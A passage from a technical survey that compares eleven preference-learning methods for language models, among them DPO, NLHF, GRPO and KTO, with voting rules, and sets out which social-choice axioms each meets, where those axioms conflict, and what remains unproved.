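Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet consistency requires the reward to rank y above z whenever people's average utility for y is higher, although they describe it as capturing "the idea of majority preference". When the minority in the running example feels strongly, B has the higher average utility, so the axiom requires B to rank above A, even though A is the Condorcet winner. Their consistency axiom is also flawed. It requires the reward fitted to everyone to agree with any preference shared by the rewards fitted to all sufficiently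 large subsets of people. Every method satisfies this, because the whole population is one of those subsets.

Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, classify axioms by which part of a decision they restrict. Some axioms restrict the profile, such as a requirement that preferences lie along a line. Others restrict the rule, the outcome, or some combination. For example, "the rule must respect unanimity" restricts the rule, while "this outcome must respect unanimity" restricts the profile and outcome together. In the running example, a linear reward model with length and formatting as features meets the requirement on the outcome, because it ranks B above C. It fails the requirement on the rule, because it reverses a unanimous preference for some other populations. Abramowitz and Mattei don't classify training methods, but their distinction is why the table below lists a method's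 general properties and its result on one example in separate columns.

### Eleven methods compared

Unless the table lists another condition, the properties hold for exact optimisation with unlimited data and a separate reward or probability for every response. For methods that use a reference policy, the results for the running example assume that this policy is uniform.

| Method | Voting-rule counterpart | Information read | Properties met | Properties failed | Running example |
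|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, DPO | Borda | Win rates (C2) and which pairs were compared | Unanimity, monotonicity | Condorcet consistency, clones; unanimity if rewards share parameters | B: 55% at τ = 1, over 99% at τ = 0.1 |
| IPO | Borda | As above | Unanimity | Condorcet consistency, clones; monotonicity when votes are added | B: 38% at τ = 1, 74% at τ = 0.1 |
| Majority labels with a small penalty | Copeland | Majority directions (C1) | Unanimity, Condorcet consistency | Clones; unanimity with linear rewards | A: 83% or more at τ = 1 for penalties up to 0.1 |
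| Soft Kemeny loss | Kemeny | Win rates (C2) | Unanimity and Condorcet consistency as T goes to zero | Arrow's independence; unanimity with linear rewards | A ranked first |
| NLHF | Maximal lottery | Win rates (C2) | With no penalty: Condorcet consistency, exact clones, lowest possible distortion | Monotonicity, approximate clones, proportionality | A: 35% at τ = 1, 99% at τ = 0.01 |
| GRPO on a fitted reward | Borda, through the reward model | Rewards | Keeps the reward's order relative to the reference policy | Ignores the size of a majority in groups of two | B: 97% at τ = 0.04 |
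| KTO | Approval voting | Good and bad labels | No voting axiom proved | Can't be computed from rankings | A or B, depending on what people call good |
| Proportional method of Kim and colleagues | None | Win rates (C2) | Monotonicity, unanimity, partial proportionality, a limit on manipulation | Condorcet consistency, clones | A 55%, B 45% |
| Random dictatorship | Itself | First choices (C3) | Strategyproofness, exact first-choice shares | Condorcet consistency | A 55%, B 45% |
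| MaxMin-RLHF | Highest minimum utility | Each group's rewards and zero point | Best result for the worst-off group, if the rewards are right | Strategyproofness | A 33%, B 67% with strong minority feelings; B with mild |
| GLHF | Maximal lottery for each group | Comparisons and group membership | NLHF's distortion bound for every group, up to sampling error | Can't give everyone the same policy and keep its advantage | A for the majority, B for the minority |

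Three of the rules in the table (Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries) always agree when there is a Condorcet winner, so how much the choice among them matters depends on how often there isn't one. Ding and colleagues report that 27% of 22,477 polls from an online voting service, which averaged 27 voters, had no Condorcet winner. Only one of 364 political elections, which averaged tens of thousands of voters, had none. Ties are more common in small groups and account for some of the difference, but the figures fit the earlier point that a small panel can show cycles that a large population lacks.

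The online polls also allowed tied rankings, as many annotation interfaces do. With ties, a developer has to decide whether to measure a majority's strength by its margin or by the number of votes on the winning side. Ding and colleagues tried both measures in the Minimax rule, which picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. The two versions chose differently in 9% of the polls that had no Condorcet winner.

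### Properties that conflict

No method can meet every criterion in the table, because some of the criteria conflict. Among rules that rank three or more responses for every population, only dictatorships satisfy both unanimity and Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. A strategyproof rule cannot guarantee good average utility in the worst case, and no rule can satisfy both first-choice proportionality and Condorcet consistency.

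A lemma in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) extends that last conflict. It concerns lottery rules that satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Population-consistency means that if the rule chooses the same lottery for two groups, it also chooses that lottery for the groups combined. Composition-consistency means that the rule treats a cluster of clones as one response, then chooses among the clones by the same method. A rule with both properties must pick the Condorcet winner whenever one exists and the population is spread almost evenly over all possible rankings. In such a population, a Condorcet winner among ten responses is the favourite of only about 10% of people, so a proportional rule would give it about 10% of the probability. A developer who wants probabilities to match first-choice shares must therefore give up one of the two properties.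 Random dictatorship violates composition-consistency, because only the people who rank the cluster first influence which clone it returns.

Condorcet-consistent rules that return a single winner have another drawback. An and Du cite Hervé Moulin's 1988 proof that, with enough voters and at least four alternatives, such a rule sometimes gives a person a better result if they don't vote. An annotator could then get a result they prefer by skipping a task.

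### What nobody has proved

Hardly any of the guarantees in the table extend to trained transformers, and Hollender and Kraiczy only conjecture that even the failure of unanimity does. An and colleagues make claims about the Kemeny and Copeland losses only for the exact optimum with unlimited data, and they don't study policies trained on the resulting rewards.

Vojnovic and Yun describe the policies that GRPO would no longer change, but this does not show that training reaches one. For KTO, nobody seems to have proved a counterpart of the Borda theorem that covers its moving baseline. The comparison with approval voting assumes that the baseline is fixed.
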